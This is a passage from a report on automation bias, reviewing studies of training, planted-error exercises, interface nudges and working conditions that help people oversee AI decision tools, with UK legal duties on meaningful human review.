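A companion trial has the same gap. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, trained physicians with access to a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The abstract cites this as evidence of a critical need for AI education, but both groups were trained, so the trial tested the effect of access to the model, not of education. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so even with training they did not get its full benefit.

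*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes second-year medical students who heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations before using a chatbot for diagnosis. They did not reliably distinguish the chatbot's helpful influence from its harmful influence. Every student heard the lecture, so the study cannot show how they would have done without it. A team including Sheikh and Alizai later tested a behavioural nudge in a trial of 72 physicians, all of whom had also had AI training.

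### Cadets and civilians

One way to fill this gap is to compare people who already have training with people who don't. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 West Point cadets, who learn about AI and military decision-making, with 702 civilians from nine countries. The civilians were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

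The switching rates of 3.9% and 9.0% mentioned earlier include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate switching rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for several differences between the groups. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested as when they read that testing was still under way (8.5% against 4.6%). The description of testing made almost no difference for civilians (11.7% against 11.4%). A course could aim to teach the sensible habit of giving more weight to a better-tested adviser.

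But West Point's training may not be the cause. The academy selects its students, and the cadets were already better at the task in practice rounds, identifying 77% of aircraft correctly compared with the civilians' 52%. They were also more likely to be men and to study science or engineering. They took the survey in 2025, whereas the civilians took it in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. Statistical adjustment can account for differences researchers measured, such as practice scores, but not for unmeasured ones, such as how cautious the cadets were before they enrolled.

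Kahn and colleagues scored everyone's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. This score did not predict who followed wrong advice once they had accounted for which group people belonged to, which counts against AI knowledge as the main explanation. Other parts of military education, or the way the academy chooses its cadets, could explain the difference. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was responsible.

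They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure probably overstates distrust. It is based on a number of rounds that matches all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the participant already agreed with the AI. Many of the "rejections" are therefore probably cases in which the participant was right at first and had nothing to change. Relative AI reliance avoids this problem because it counts only people who started with a wrong answer.

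### Studies with an untrained group

The most direct way to measure a course's effect is to assign people, preferably at random, to take it or not, and then give everyone the same task. Two recent studies had an untrained or barely trained comparison group, but both involved school students.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. The workshop explained how language models work and fail, and pupils practised judging a chatbot's answers and improving their requests. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested request to the chatbot. Half of these requests left out important information, which made a vague or incomplete answer likely.

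Workshop pupils used 51.5% of the poor requests unchanged, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils. When they used one, they were about twice as likely to ask a follow-up question (59.2% against 27.9%). They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, but their final scores were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3.

The pupils had also filled in questionnaires about their attitudes to AI and their thinking habits. Their answers barely correlated with their scores (0.01 and 0.04), which is further evidence against evaluating a course by questionnaire.

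The school's timetable determined which classes attended, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as ability in science. Another 27 workshop pupils missed the test. If weaker pupils were more likely to be absent, the workshop would seem more effective than it was. The test also came too soon to show whether the new habits lasted.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, assigned students at random but tested a much shorter lesson. Nineteen Estonian students in their last year of school read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. Another 17 read only a brief introduction. Both groups then worked on eight maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, four of which were wrong.

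| | Full text | Brief introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong suggestions | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected correct suggestions | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Handled suggestions appropriately | 57.2% | 62.5% |

The drop in accepting wrong suggestions could easily be due to chance, but the rise in rejecting correct ones probably isn't. The text seems to have made students more suspicious of suggestions without helping them tell right from wrong ones. Yet those who read it felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, so they would have rated the lesson well on a feedback form.

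Across both groups, students rejected 69 wrong suggestions but solved the puzzle in only 22 of those cases. An operator who correctly doubts a tool still needs to know enough about the subject to reach a better answer.

This experiment involved only 36 students and about four minutes of reading, so it is weak evidence about what a 20-hour course can achieve. Puppart and Aru also cite two experiments in which short texts worked better. Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake, and Chiang and Yin reduced over-reliance by warning people that an AI's performance drops on unfamiliar data. Chiang and Yin's text told people when to be careful, which may be more useful than a general list of limitations.

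### Warnings and general training in bias

Organisations often rely on a short instruction instead of a course. *Check the Box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023) tested such instructions on people who selected job applicants using an AI dashboard. One group read general information about the system, another read that it could make errors, and a third read that they were responsible for the decision. Those who read about errors checked the applicants' details more thoroughly, but those who read about their responsibility did not.

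This is a problem for courses that mainly remind staff that they are accountable. Actually holding people accountable reduced errors in Skitka and Mosier's simulator studies, but telling staff that they are responsible is a weaker incentive.

In the same experiment, people who checked more thoroughly also chose more suitable applicants. However, conscientious people may both check more and choose better, so this does not prove that the warning improved anyone's choices.

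General warnings can also do harm. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau asked people to classify images with the help of AI advice that got worse during the experiment. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, from their German research centre, TRR 318, reports that urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. More checking does not necessarily lead to better decisions, so an evaluation needs to measure both.

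Training about bias in general has a better record. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge and colleagues had people either play a computer game or watch a video about errors such as anchoring and confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits what one already believes). The game, which included practice and personal feedback, reduced participants' bias scores by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced them by at least 19% at both points.

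A single session can have a lasting effect, and practice with feedback seems to help more than watching. But the scores came from questions designed to reveal these biases, and participants were not using an AI tool. A game about anchoring also would not have taught participants in *Bias in the Loop* the reporting rules they needed.

### How an organisation can test its own course

A council could train a randomly chosen half of its care workers first and the other half a few months later. Before the second half take the course, both groups would decide the same set of closed cases, for which the council has good evidence of the right decision. Each care worker would record a judgement before seeing the tool's output and another afterwards. The council could then compare the two groups' relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. All the care workers would still get the training, and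 the test would not affect the families in the closed cases.

Recording a first judgement may make people think harder than they would at work, where they often see the score first. Both groups would record one, so the comparison would still be fair, but both might perform better in the test than in practice.

A test soon after the course also can't show how staff behave once they are used to the tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They recommend measuring several effects separately. The immediate effect is what happens the first time people receive the tool's help. The habituation effect is the difference between people who have used the tool all along and people who are seeing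 it for the first time. The skilling effect is how people perform after losing the tool, compared with people who never had it.

Wang and Baiocchi would estimate these by having people start and stop using the tool at different, randomly chosen times. The council could more simply repeat its test after six months and include some cases without a score. If trained staff had returned to the untrained group's original rates, they would need a refresher. If they had become worse at deciding without the score, the tool might be weakening their judgement.

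The main obstacle is the number of cases needed. Suppose the course raises relative self-reliance from 65% to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the council would need about 138 cases per group in which the care worker was right at first and the tool was wrong. Such cases made up only 48 of the 736 decisions in Chanda and colleagues' study. At that rate, each group would have to make about 2,100 decisions, and somewhat more in practice because decisions by the same person tend to be alike. A more accurate tool would raise the number further, unless the council chose cases that it already knew the tool had got wrong.

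## Practice with planted errors

If an organisation knows of cases its tool got wrong, it can use them for teaching as well as testing. A planted error is a wrong output that someone inserts on purpose, in training or live work, to see whether the operator catches it. Planted errors let operators find out whether they would notice a failure, which they can't learn from a warning that the tool can fail.

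### Being warned and being caught out

The best evidence comes from experiments in Berlin in which engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. The system regulates oxygen, pressure and other cabin conditions, and occasionally develops a fault such as a leaking valve. An automated aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and proposes a repair. Students can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stays hidden until they click on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the software can record which evidence each student looked at. Two side tasks, including writing down a gas level every minute, take up some of the students' attention.

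Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used this simulation in the 2008 experiment on Leslie's reading list. They told all the students that the aid might fail, but showed only some of them wrong diagnoses during training. Those students later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the rest. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that 21% of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, and that those participants had generally checked less than the others.

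A larger experiment tested whether experience of failure also prevents the commission error. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, warned all 88 students to check every diagnosis. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. Everyone then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had only been warned followed this wrong diagnosis (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had already seen the aid fail (5%). The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no clear difference.

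Students in this simulation quickly found out when they had accepted a wrong diagnosis, because the alarm stayed red and they had to keep controlling the system by hand. Care workers get no such signal, so a trainer has to tell them when they have made this mistake.

Of the 11 students who followed the last wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had opened them all, but four could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid. A trainer should therefore ask trainees what the evidence in a file shows, not only whether they opened it.

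In their review from the same year, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The Berlin results do not contradict this, since two students still made the error after seeing the aid fail. The results suggest that experience can make the error less common, at least for a few hours. The experiments did not test whether the effect lasts for months or extends to cases without a clear right answer.

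### One kind of error at a time

Practice with one kind of error may not protect against another. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes a companion study of 23 students, all warned that the aid could fail. For about half of them, the aid also raised no alarm for two of the ten faults in training, but every diagnosis it gave in training was correct. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last.

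| Error in the test | Only warned | Had experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Students who had experienced missed alarms looked at more readings while everything seemed normal (19 a minute, against 14 in the warned group), and far fewer of them overlooked the first fault without an alarm. The difference disappeared at the second such fault, probably because the warned group had learned the same lesson from the first. But experiencing missed alarms did not make students check diagnoses more carefully, and most people in both groups followed the wrong diagnosis.

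The study had only 23 students, so it could have missed a modest benefit. However, the team had found the reverse pattern in 2006, when students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more closely but did not monitor the system more while the aid was silent. The researchers concluded that training should include failures of every function. Practice with false flags may not help care workers notice families whom the software never flags.

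### Learning where a tool fails

An operator who has seen a tool fail may check everything more carefully, but knowing which cases to check would save time. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) developed a way to find such cases and teach people to recognise them.

The method starts with data on how people perform alone and when they choose to use the AI's answer. An algorithm then searches for groups of similar cases in which people's present habits lead to avoidable errors. For each group, it compares those habits with a simple rule, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI":

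gain = errors with present habits − errors when following the rule

Suppose people make 30 errors on 100 images of empty roads at night, but would make only 18 if they always used the AI. That is 12 fewer errors, so this group of images is worth teaching. The algorithm also requires that each group be neither too small nor too large, and that most of its cases favour the same choice.

Next, a language model describes the group in words, using examples from inside and outside it. The software looks for cases outside the group that the description fits and cases inside it that the description fits badly, and the language model revises the description. In one example, the language model first described motorways at night without mentioning that they were empty. It added the lack of traffic after the software found a busy street that resembled the description.

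Each lesson begins with a practice case. The trainee sees the AI's output, answers the case, and learns whether they and the AI were right. They then see the description of the group, the rule, further examples, and how accurate people and the AI are on such cases. At the end, they repeat the lessons in which they made a mistake.

Mozannar and colleagues tested this on online workers who had to say whether blurred photographs of roads contained a traffic light.

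| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% |
| People with the AI, after the lessons | 82.6% |
| People with the AI, after simpler lessons | 80.4% |

The lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points compared with no lessons, and people also answered faster. Both groups had seen a card showing the AI's accuracy on different kinds of image, so the gain was on top of any benefit from the card. The simpler lessons offered practice and feedback but no descriptions, and used groups found by another method. People who took them did not do clearly better than people who had no lessons, but the 2.2-point gap between the two kinds of lesson could also be due to chance. The experiment therefore does not show how much the descriptions contributed.

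In a second task, people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older language model. They scored 75.0% without the lessons and 74.4% with them. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons made little difference because the AI was far more accurate than people working alone (73% against 53%) and its explanations often showed when it was unsure. People who saw the rules beside each question but had no lessons scored 69.8%, though this drop could be due to chance.

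The written descriptions may still be useful, because people often fail to work out the pattern for themselves. In the team's earlier version of the method, trainees wrote their own descriptions of where the AI did well or badly. Only half of these were accurate, and the trainees who wrote accurate ones performed better than the rest.

A council could apply the same idea without the algorithm. It could compare its staff's unaided decisions with the tool's on several hundred closed cases, and look for types of family where either the staff or the tool does much better. It should then check any differences on cases it did not use in the search.

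### Planted weapons in airport baggage

Airports plant errors in the live work of security screeners, who examine X-ray images of bags for weapons. Real weapons are so rare that screeners get little feedback and tend to miss more of them. Threat image projection addresses both problems by inserting a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing it that year.

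Screeners see one message when they find a planted item and another if they miss it within a set time. Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* describes a third message, which appears if a screener reports a threat in an image without a planted one. The manufacturer, Rapiscan Systems, explains on its page *Threat Image Projection* that supervisors can choose which kinds of planted items appear and how often.

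*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) notes that at many airports under EU rules, screeners who find too few planted items must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Screeners at the European airport in that study found 88% of the planted items.

But planted items can look fake. When 51 screeners rated 600 images from the airport, they judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had placed the item among loose belongings in a tray, and 8% when the item was in a bag. Screeners who learn to recognise the fakes could score well without being good at finding real weapons.

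This also tests searching, because the screener has no advice to accept or reject. The closest equivalent for a decision-support tool is a case where the tool should have raised a flag but did not. Airport practice gives no direct evidence about wrong recommendations.

### Exercises for students and managers

Medical schools and companies have also begun to run practice exercises with AI advice. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, the exercise that followed the lecture on AI, 185 students ranked the possible diagnoses in a case, consulted a chatbot and then ranked them again. The second ranking was more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the chatbot than did the students whose accuracy had not changed. The exercise did not rely on planted errors, but it recorded each student's first ranking, so a teacher could show those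 26 students where the advice had misled them.

Some companies train staff with deliberately wrong recommendations, according to a column in Business Standard. Loan officers may receive a misleading risk rating, clinicians a false alarm, and personnel managers a biased shortlist. They have to identify the problem, justify stepping in and document their reasons. The column doesn't name these companies or give any results. Such an exercise also needs correct recommendations, because otherwise trainees could pass by rejecting everything.

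### A session for care workers

The council in the Smith case could build a three-hour session from 30 short summaries of closed cases, allowing about six minutes for each. The trainer should first choose which types of error to plant, preferably ones the tool has already made, and include at least one for each task the tool performs.

| Cases | The tool's output | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Correct and unsurprising | Accept it |
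| 6 | Correct but surprising | Check it, then accept it |
| 4 | A flag caused by false referrals | Override it |
| 4 | No flag, although the visit notes describe a child in danger | Override it |
| 2 | A low score because a database fault hid earlier referrals | Report the fault and assess the family without the score |

A third of these outputs are wrong, which is probably far more than staff would see at work. With a realistic error rate of 5%, 30 cases would contain only one or two errors, too few to cover every type. The trainer should therefore say at the start that errors are unusually common in the session, without saying how many, and give the tool's real error rates at the end.

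For each case, trainees write down a decision and the evidence for it before they see the tool's output. They then see the output and make a final decision. The trainer needs both decisions to calculate the two reliance rates.

Trainees should get feedback after each case, while they still remember their reasoning. It should cover the right decision, whether the tool was right, which entry in the file could have revealed an error, and how often that error occurs in live work. Trainees who rejected a correct output need the same attention as those who accepted a wrong one. At the end, everyone works through new examples of the types of case they got wrong.

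The council should then retest staff after about three months, with new cases mixed into an ordinary working day. In TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support*, Colin Walsh of Vanderbilt University Medical Center points out that people in a simulation have an hour set aside and no pager going off. Good results in training may therefore not carry over to the office. To match normal work, some of the retest cases should also show the tool's score from the start, if staff usually see it then.

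### What eight out of ten means

Suppose a care worker catches eight of the ten planted errors. Their estimated catch rate for such errors is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 97%. A person with a true rate of 44% would catch eight or more out of ten about 2.5% of the time, and a person with a true rate of 97% would catch eight or fewer about as rarely.

| Errors caught | 95% confidence interval |
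|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| 16 of 20 | 56% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 66% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

A pass mark would therefore misjudge many people. If the council required trainees to catch seven of ten errors, someone who catches 80% of errors in the long run would fail 12% of the time, and someone who catches only 60% would pass 38% of the time. The council would learn even less about how well a trainee catches any one type of error, because each trainee sees only two to four examples of it.

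The results are more informative when the council combines them. If 30 care workers together catch 240 of 300 planted errors, the interval is roughly 75% to 84%, or somewhat wider because they all saw the same cases. That is precise enough to judge the course and to find a type of error that most staff miss.

Planting errors in live work can collect more data on each person, but only slowly. An operator who decides five cases a day, with a planted error in 1% of them, would see ten planted errors in 200 working days. The results would apply to real errors only if the planted ones were about as hard to spot.

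The trainer should report both the number of errors caught and the number of correct outputs rejected, because a trainee who overrode every output in the session above would catch all ten errors.

### Distrust, false impressions and real families

Practice with errors can make people trust a tool less than its accuracy warrants. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, students' trust fell sharply after the tool's first wrong diagnosis and took about 20 correct ones to recover. These students kept checking throughout, opening 97% of the relevant readings, compared with 92% among those who had not seen an early failure. The extra checking took no more time on average, but each check needed only a few clicks, whereas a care worker might have to telephone a school or visit a family again. The experiment did not measure how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so it cannot show whether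 their distrust did any harm.

Planting errors in live work also makes the tool seem to fail more often than it does. If a tool is wrong in 2% of cases and the council plants errors in another 2%, staff will see twice as many errors as the tool makes. Airports want screeners to expect more weapons than there are, since a false suspicion usually leads only to a second look at a bag. But staff who expect too many errors from a decision-support tool may override good advice. The council can limit this by revealing every planted error soon afterwards and regularly publishing the tool's real error rate.

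The greater risk is to children and families. If the council planted a low score in the file of a child in danger and the care worker missed the error, the child could be harmed. A planted high score could lead to an unnecessary investigation, and a false score left in the file could mislead later readers. Airport screeners learn almost at once that a gun was added to the image of a real bag, but a decision about a family can take days, and the wrong score could influence the care worker's opinion even after the council corrects it.

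The council can avoid most of these risks by planting whole cases, either fictional families or disguised copies of closed cases, with a wrong score attached. The software can reveal the test before anyone telephones a school or visits an address. Planted cases still take staff time away from real families, so there should be few of them. The council should tell staff that it runs such tests, though it need not say when. It should also tell them that it will not discipline anyone over a handful of results, because ten cases show too little for that to be fair.

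## Working conditions and legal duties

A care worker who has learned to spot a tool's errors still needs time to look for them, access to the evidence and permission to act on it. The employer controls all three, and withholding them can make even good training useless.

### Two missile systems, two sets of instructions

The US Army and Navy run similar automated air-defence systems under different rules. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's AEGIS. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar, and both can either leave identification and firing to the crew or do everything automatically unless someone stops them.

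The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics later said the training consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. Patriot also had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. In Iraq in 2003, it was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, it misidentified coalition aircraft, and a total of three people on board were killed. In some of the incidents, Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person had confirmed the wrong identification.

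The Navy gives its crews a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify a contact, and they can do this by hand even when AEGIS is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warns that the equipment for telling friends from enemies may be faulty. But in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with AEGIS, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military aircraft.

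Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's rules can create automation bias, and that neither approach is fail-safe. The comparison cannot show which approach is safer, because it rests on a few disasters in different wars and leaves out the decisions that crews got right. The manual also dates from three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it is poor evidence of what that crew had learned. The crew may have misread the display under stress, without distrusting it.

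The Patriot case is more relevant to an office, because the organisation itself gave the instruction to rely on the system. A council does something similar, though with less at stake at any moment, if its software preselects "accept" or if staff have to give reasons only when they disagree with the software.

Staff also need to know when a tool changes. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, which killed 346 people, and a near miss were linked to new software that Boeing had not explained well to pilots. In 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to make drivers pay more attention while using its steering software. It issued a software update with notes that drivers could skip, and provided no training. A council that installs a new version of its risk model should tell care workers what has changed before they see the first new score.

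### Time, evidence and authority

Suppose a proper check of a flagged family takes 20 minutes, and a care worker has to clear 30 flags in a seven-hour day. The worker can properly check at most 21 of them, even without breaks or other work, and training can't add the time needed for the other nine. The council has to employ more staff, raise fewer flags or decide openly which flags can go unchecked.

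Operators also need evidence that does not come from the tool. The hotline staff in Allegheny County could correct some wrong scores because they heard the allegations and could open the original records. Managers have to take contrary evidence seriously. In the British Post Office scandal, a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. The system did not use AI, but Kahn and colleagues count the case as automation bias because people accepted its figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong.

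Reviewers also need real authority to override the system. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) summarises early advice from the ICO that reviewers should be confident they will not be penalised for overriding a system. The ICO also wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the output and could not show that they had assessed it.

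The second half of that test matters because frequent agreement proves little. If a tool is wrong in 5% of cases, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 95% of the time. A long unbroken run of agreement is more informative, because a reviewer who caught every error would agree 60 times in a row only about 5% of the time (0.95^60). A manager who sees such a run has a reason to read the cases, though in a large team someone will have one by luck. A quota for overrides would be worse than no monitoring, since staff could meet it by rejecting good advice.

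### Changing the order of work

An employer can also change when operators see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before they accept a suggestion. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions, some of them wrong. In one design, people made their own choice before seeing the suggestion. In another they had to wait for it, and in the third they saw it only if they asked.

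Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an organisation that chose its software by staff feedback might choose a design that does less to prevent over-reliance. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking most, although they may have needed less help than others.

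Deciding before consulting the AI does not always improve the final answer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who did so scored no higher than those who saw the AI's answer first. When the tool is better than the operator, holding on to a first answer can make the final one worse. The main benefit may be that a council that records its staff's first and final judgements can calculate their two reliance rates.

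A trial published in June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a different change to the screen. In the trial, 72 physicians, all with AI training, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Physicians in the treatment group saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. For each case, they also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light, based on the average rating of three language models from different families. The control group saw only the recommendations.

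The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), averaged over all six cases. If the whole benefit came from the three cases with errors, the difference in those cases would be about 15 points, but some of the benefit may have come from physicians trusting the sound advice more.

Everyone in the trial had taken AI training, so the result suggests that changes to the screen can help in ways that the training had not. It does not show which of the two cues worked. The traffic light was more than a nudge, because it gave physicians new information about where the errors were. Its value depends on how well the three models judge the cases. Language models often make the same errors, and a green light beside a shared error could make an operator less careful than no light would. A council would need to measure how often that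 happens before adopting the idea.

### What operators stand to lose

Fear of blame can push an operator to accept or to reject an AI system's advice. In a 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The jurors sided with the patient 73% of the time when an AI system had detected the bleed, and 50% of the time when the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to accept every AI flag, including false alarms, because rejecting one leaves evidence for a lawsuit.

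A mock-juror study in *Nature Health* (2026), with 282 participants, suggests that the order of work also affects blame. Jurors judged a radiologist more leniently for reading the scan both before and after seeing the AI's finding than for reading it only once, with the finding already available, even though the error and the harm were the same.

Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, so the size of these effects could differ in court. English courts also rarely use juries in negligence cases. Employers should still take the studies seriously, because operators may reasonably protect themselves at the decision subject's expense. In child protection, fear of blame could lead staff to investigate every flagged family. An employer can reduce this fear by promising in writing to support any decision that staff reached by the agreed steps and recorded at the time, whether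 or not it matched the tool's output.

### Does human oversight excuse bad tools?

Ben Green doubts that better conditions are enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and made two objections. The first is that people cannot reliably provide the oversight the policies require, as the experiments on automation bias and mistaken overrides suggest. The second is that the policies make faulty tools easier to adopt, because an agency can answer any complaint about a tool's accuracy or fairness by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. If that decision is wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person.

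Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it. Green does not conclude that software should decide alone.

Others would rather strengthen oversight. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024), an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the system and the situation, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. On this view, rubber-stamping is a sign that the job lacks one of these, which the employer can often supply. Kahn and colleagues accept that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident, but they think well-adjusted human and technical safeguards offer the best chance of reducing the risk.

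The two sides mostly disagree about what to do while it is unknown whether oversight works. Green would keep the tool out of use, whereas someone who wants to strengthen oversight might introduce it with training and close monitoring. The evidence supports Green's position when operators cannot see the error in a single case. Doctors who reviewed patients one at a time did little to correct the cost-based algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, and more time per patient would probably not have revealed the problem. Oversight has worked better where errors are visible, as some were in Allegheny County. Before a tool goes live, a council can test staff on closed cases to find out whether they can see the tool's errors, which is close to what Green asks for.

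### United Kingdom: when a human decision counts as automated

Under British law, an employer's duties depend partly on whether its reviewers play a meaningful part in decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, rewrote the rules on automated decisions in the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. The law treats a decision as solely automated when no person played a meaningful part in it, and as significant when it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person concerned. The new rules generally allow decisions that are both, most of which were previously prohibited, as long as the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

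An organisation still can't fully automate a significant decision that uses sensitive data, such as health records, unless it has the person's explicit consent or meets certain legal conditions. Suppose the Smiths' file included a parent's medical history, and a care worker approved the recommendation without reading anything. The council would believe that a person had decided, but the decision could legally count as fully automated and might be unlawful.

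The Act does not mention training or specify what "meaningful" requires, except that organisations must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can define the term further by regulation. The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is not entirely automated if a human had an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence it.

The ICO fills in the detail in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) ("ADM" is automated decision-making), involvement must be active and more than a token gesture. The person should:

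- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it;
- be suitably trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take the relevant data and factors into account.

These criteria apply to every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Someone must also review each decision before the organisation applies it, and the organisation should keep a record of the review. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager's review of the data before issuing a warning counts as meaningful involvement. Designing the system or entering the data is not enough to make a person meaningfully involved in the decision.

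The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) covers a different person, the reviewer who reconsiders a fully automated decision when someone asks. This reviewer should have similar training and authority, and access to all the relevant data and original facts. Organisations should monitor how often reviewers change decisions, because frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. Organisations normally have one month to act on a request.

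The draft leaves employers to decide how long training should last, how to test it, and how much time a review needs. Its two chapters on human involvement and safeguards do not name automation bias, although Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems* shows that the ICO had listed it as a risk to meaningful review several years earlier. The draft asks for training on "bias and discrimination", which a trainer could easily take to mean only bias in the system.

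EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that the guidance covers an extremely narrow class of decisions. These safeguards don't cover decisions that receive a meaningful human review, so a person's protection can depend on who judges whether the review was meaningful. However, LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local-government technology office and a law firm, notes that many of these decisions are still subject to duties of review and transparency under wider data protection law or public-sector rules.

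### What employers call decision support

In a government survey quoted in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, and 2% reported no oversight. These answers do not show what the checks involved.

For its work on recruitment, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers over a year. Many described their software as decision support, but Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the regulator often found no meaningful human involvement in practice. For example, a recruiter who sees only the applicants the software has shortlisted has no part in rejecting the rest.

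Reviewing only some applications can also be unfair. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* says that employers who include meaningful human involvement must apply it to every candidate at the same stage. If a recruiter reads only the applications near the cut-off, software alone rejects the candidates further down.

The employers took part voluntarily and the ICO did not audit them, so the findings cannot show how common the problem is. Employers willing to talk to a regulator may well be more careful than others. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) reports that the regulator also wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making automated decisions about candidates, and that they agreed to act on its recommendations.

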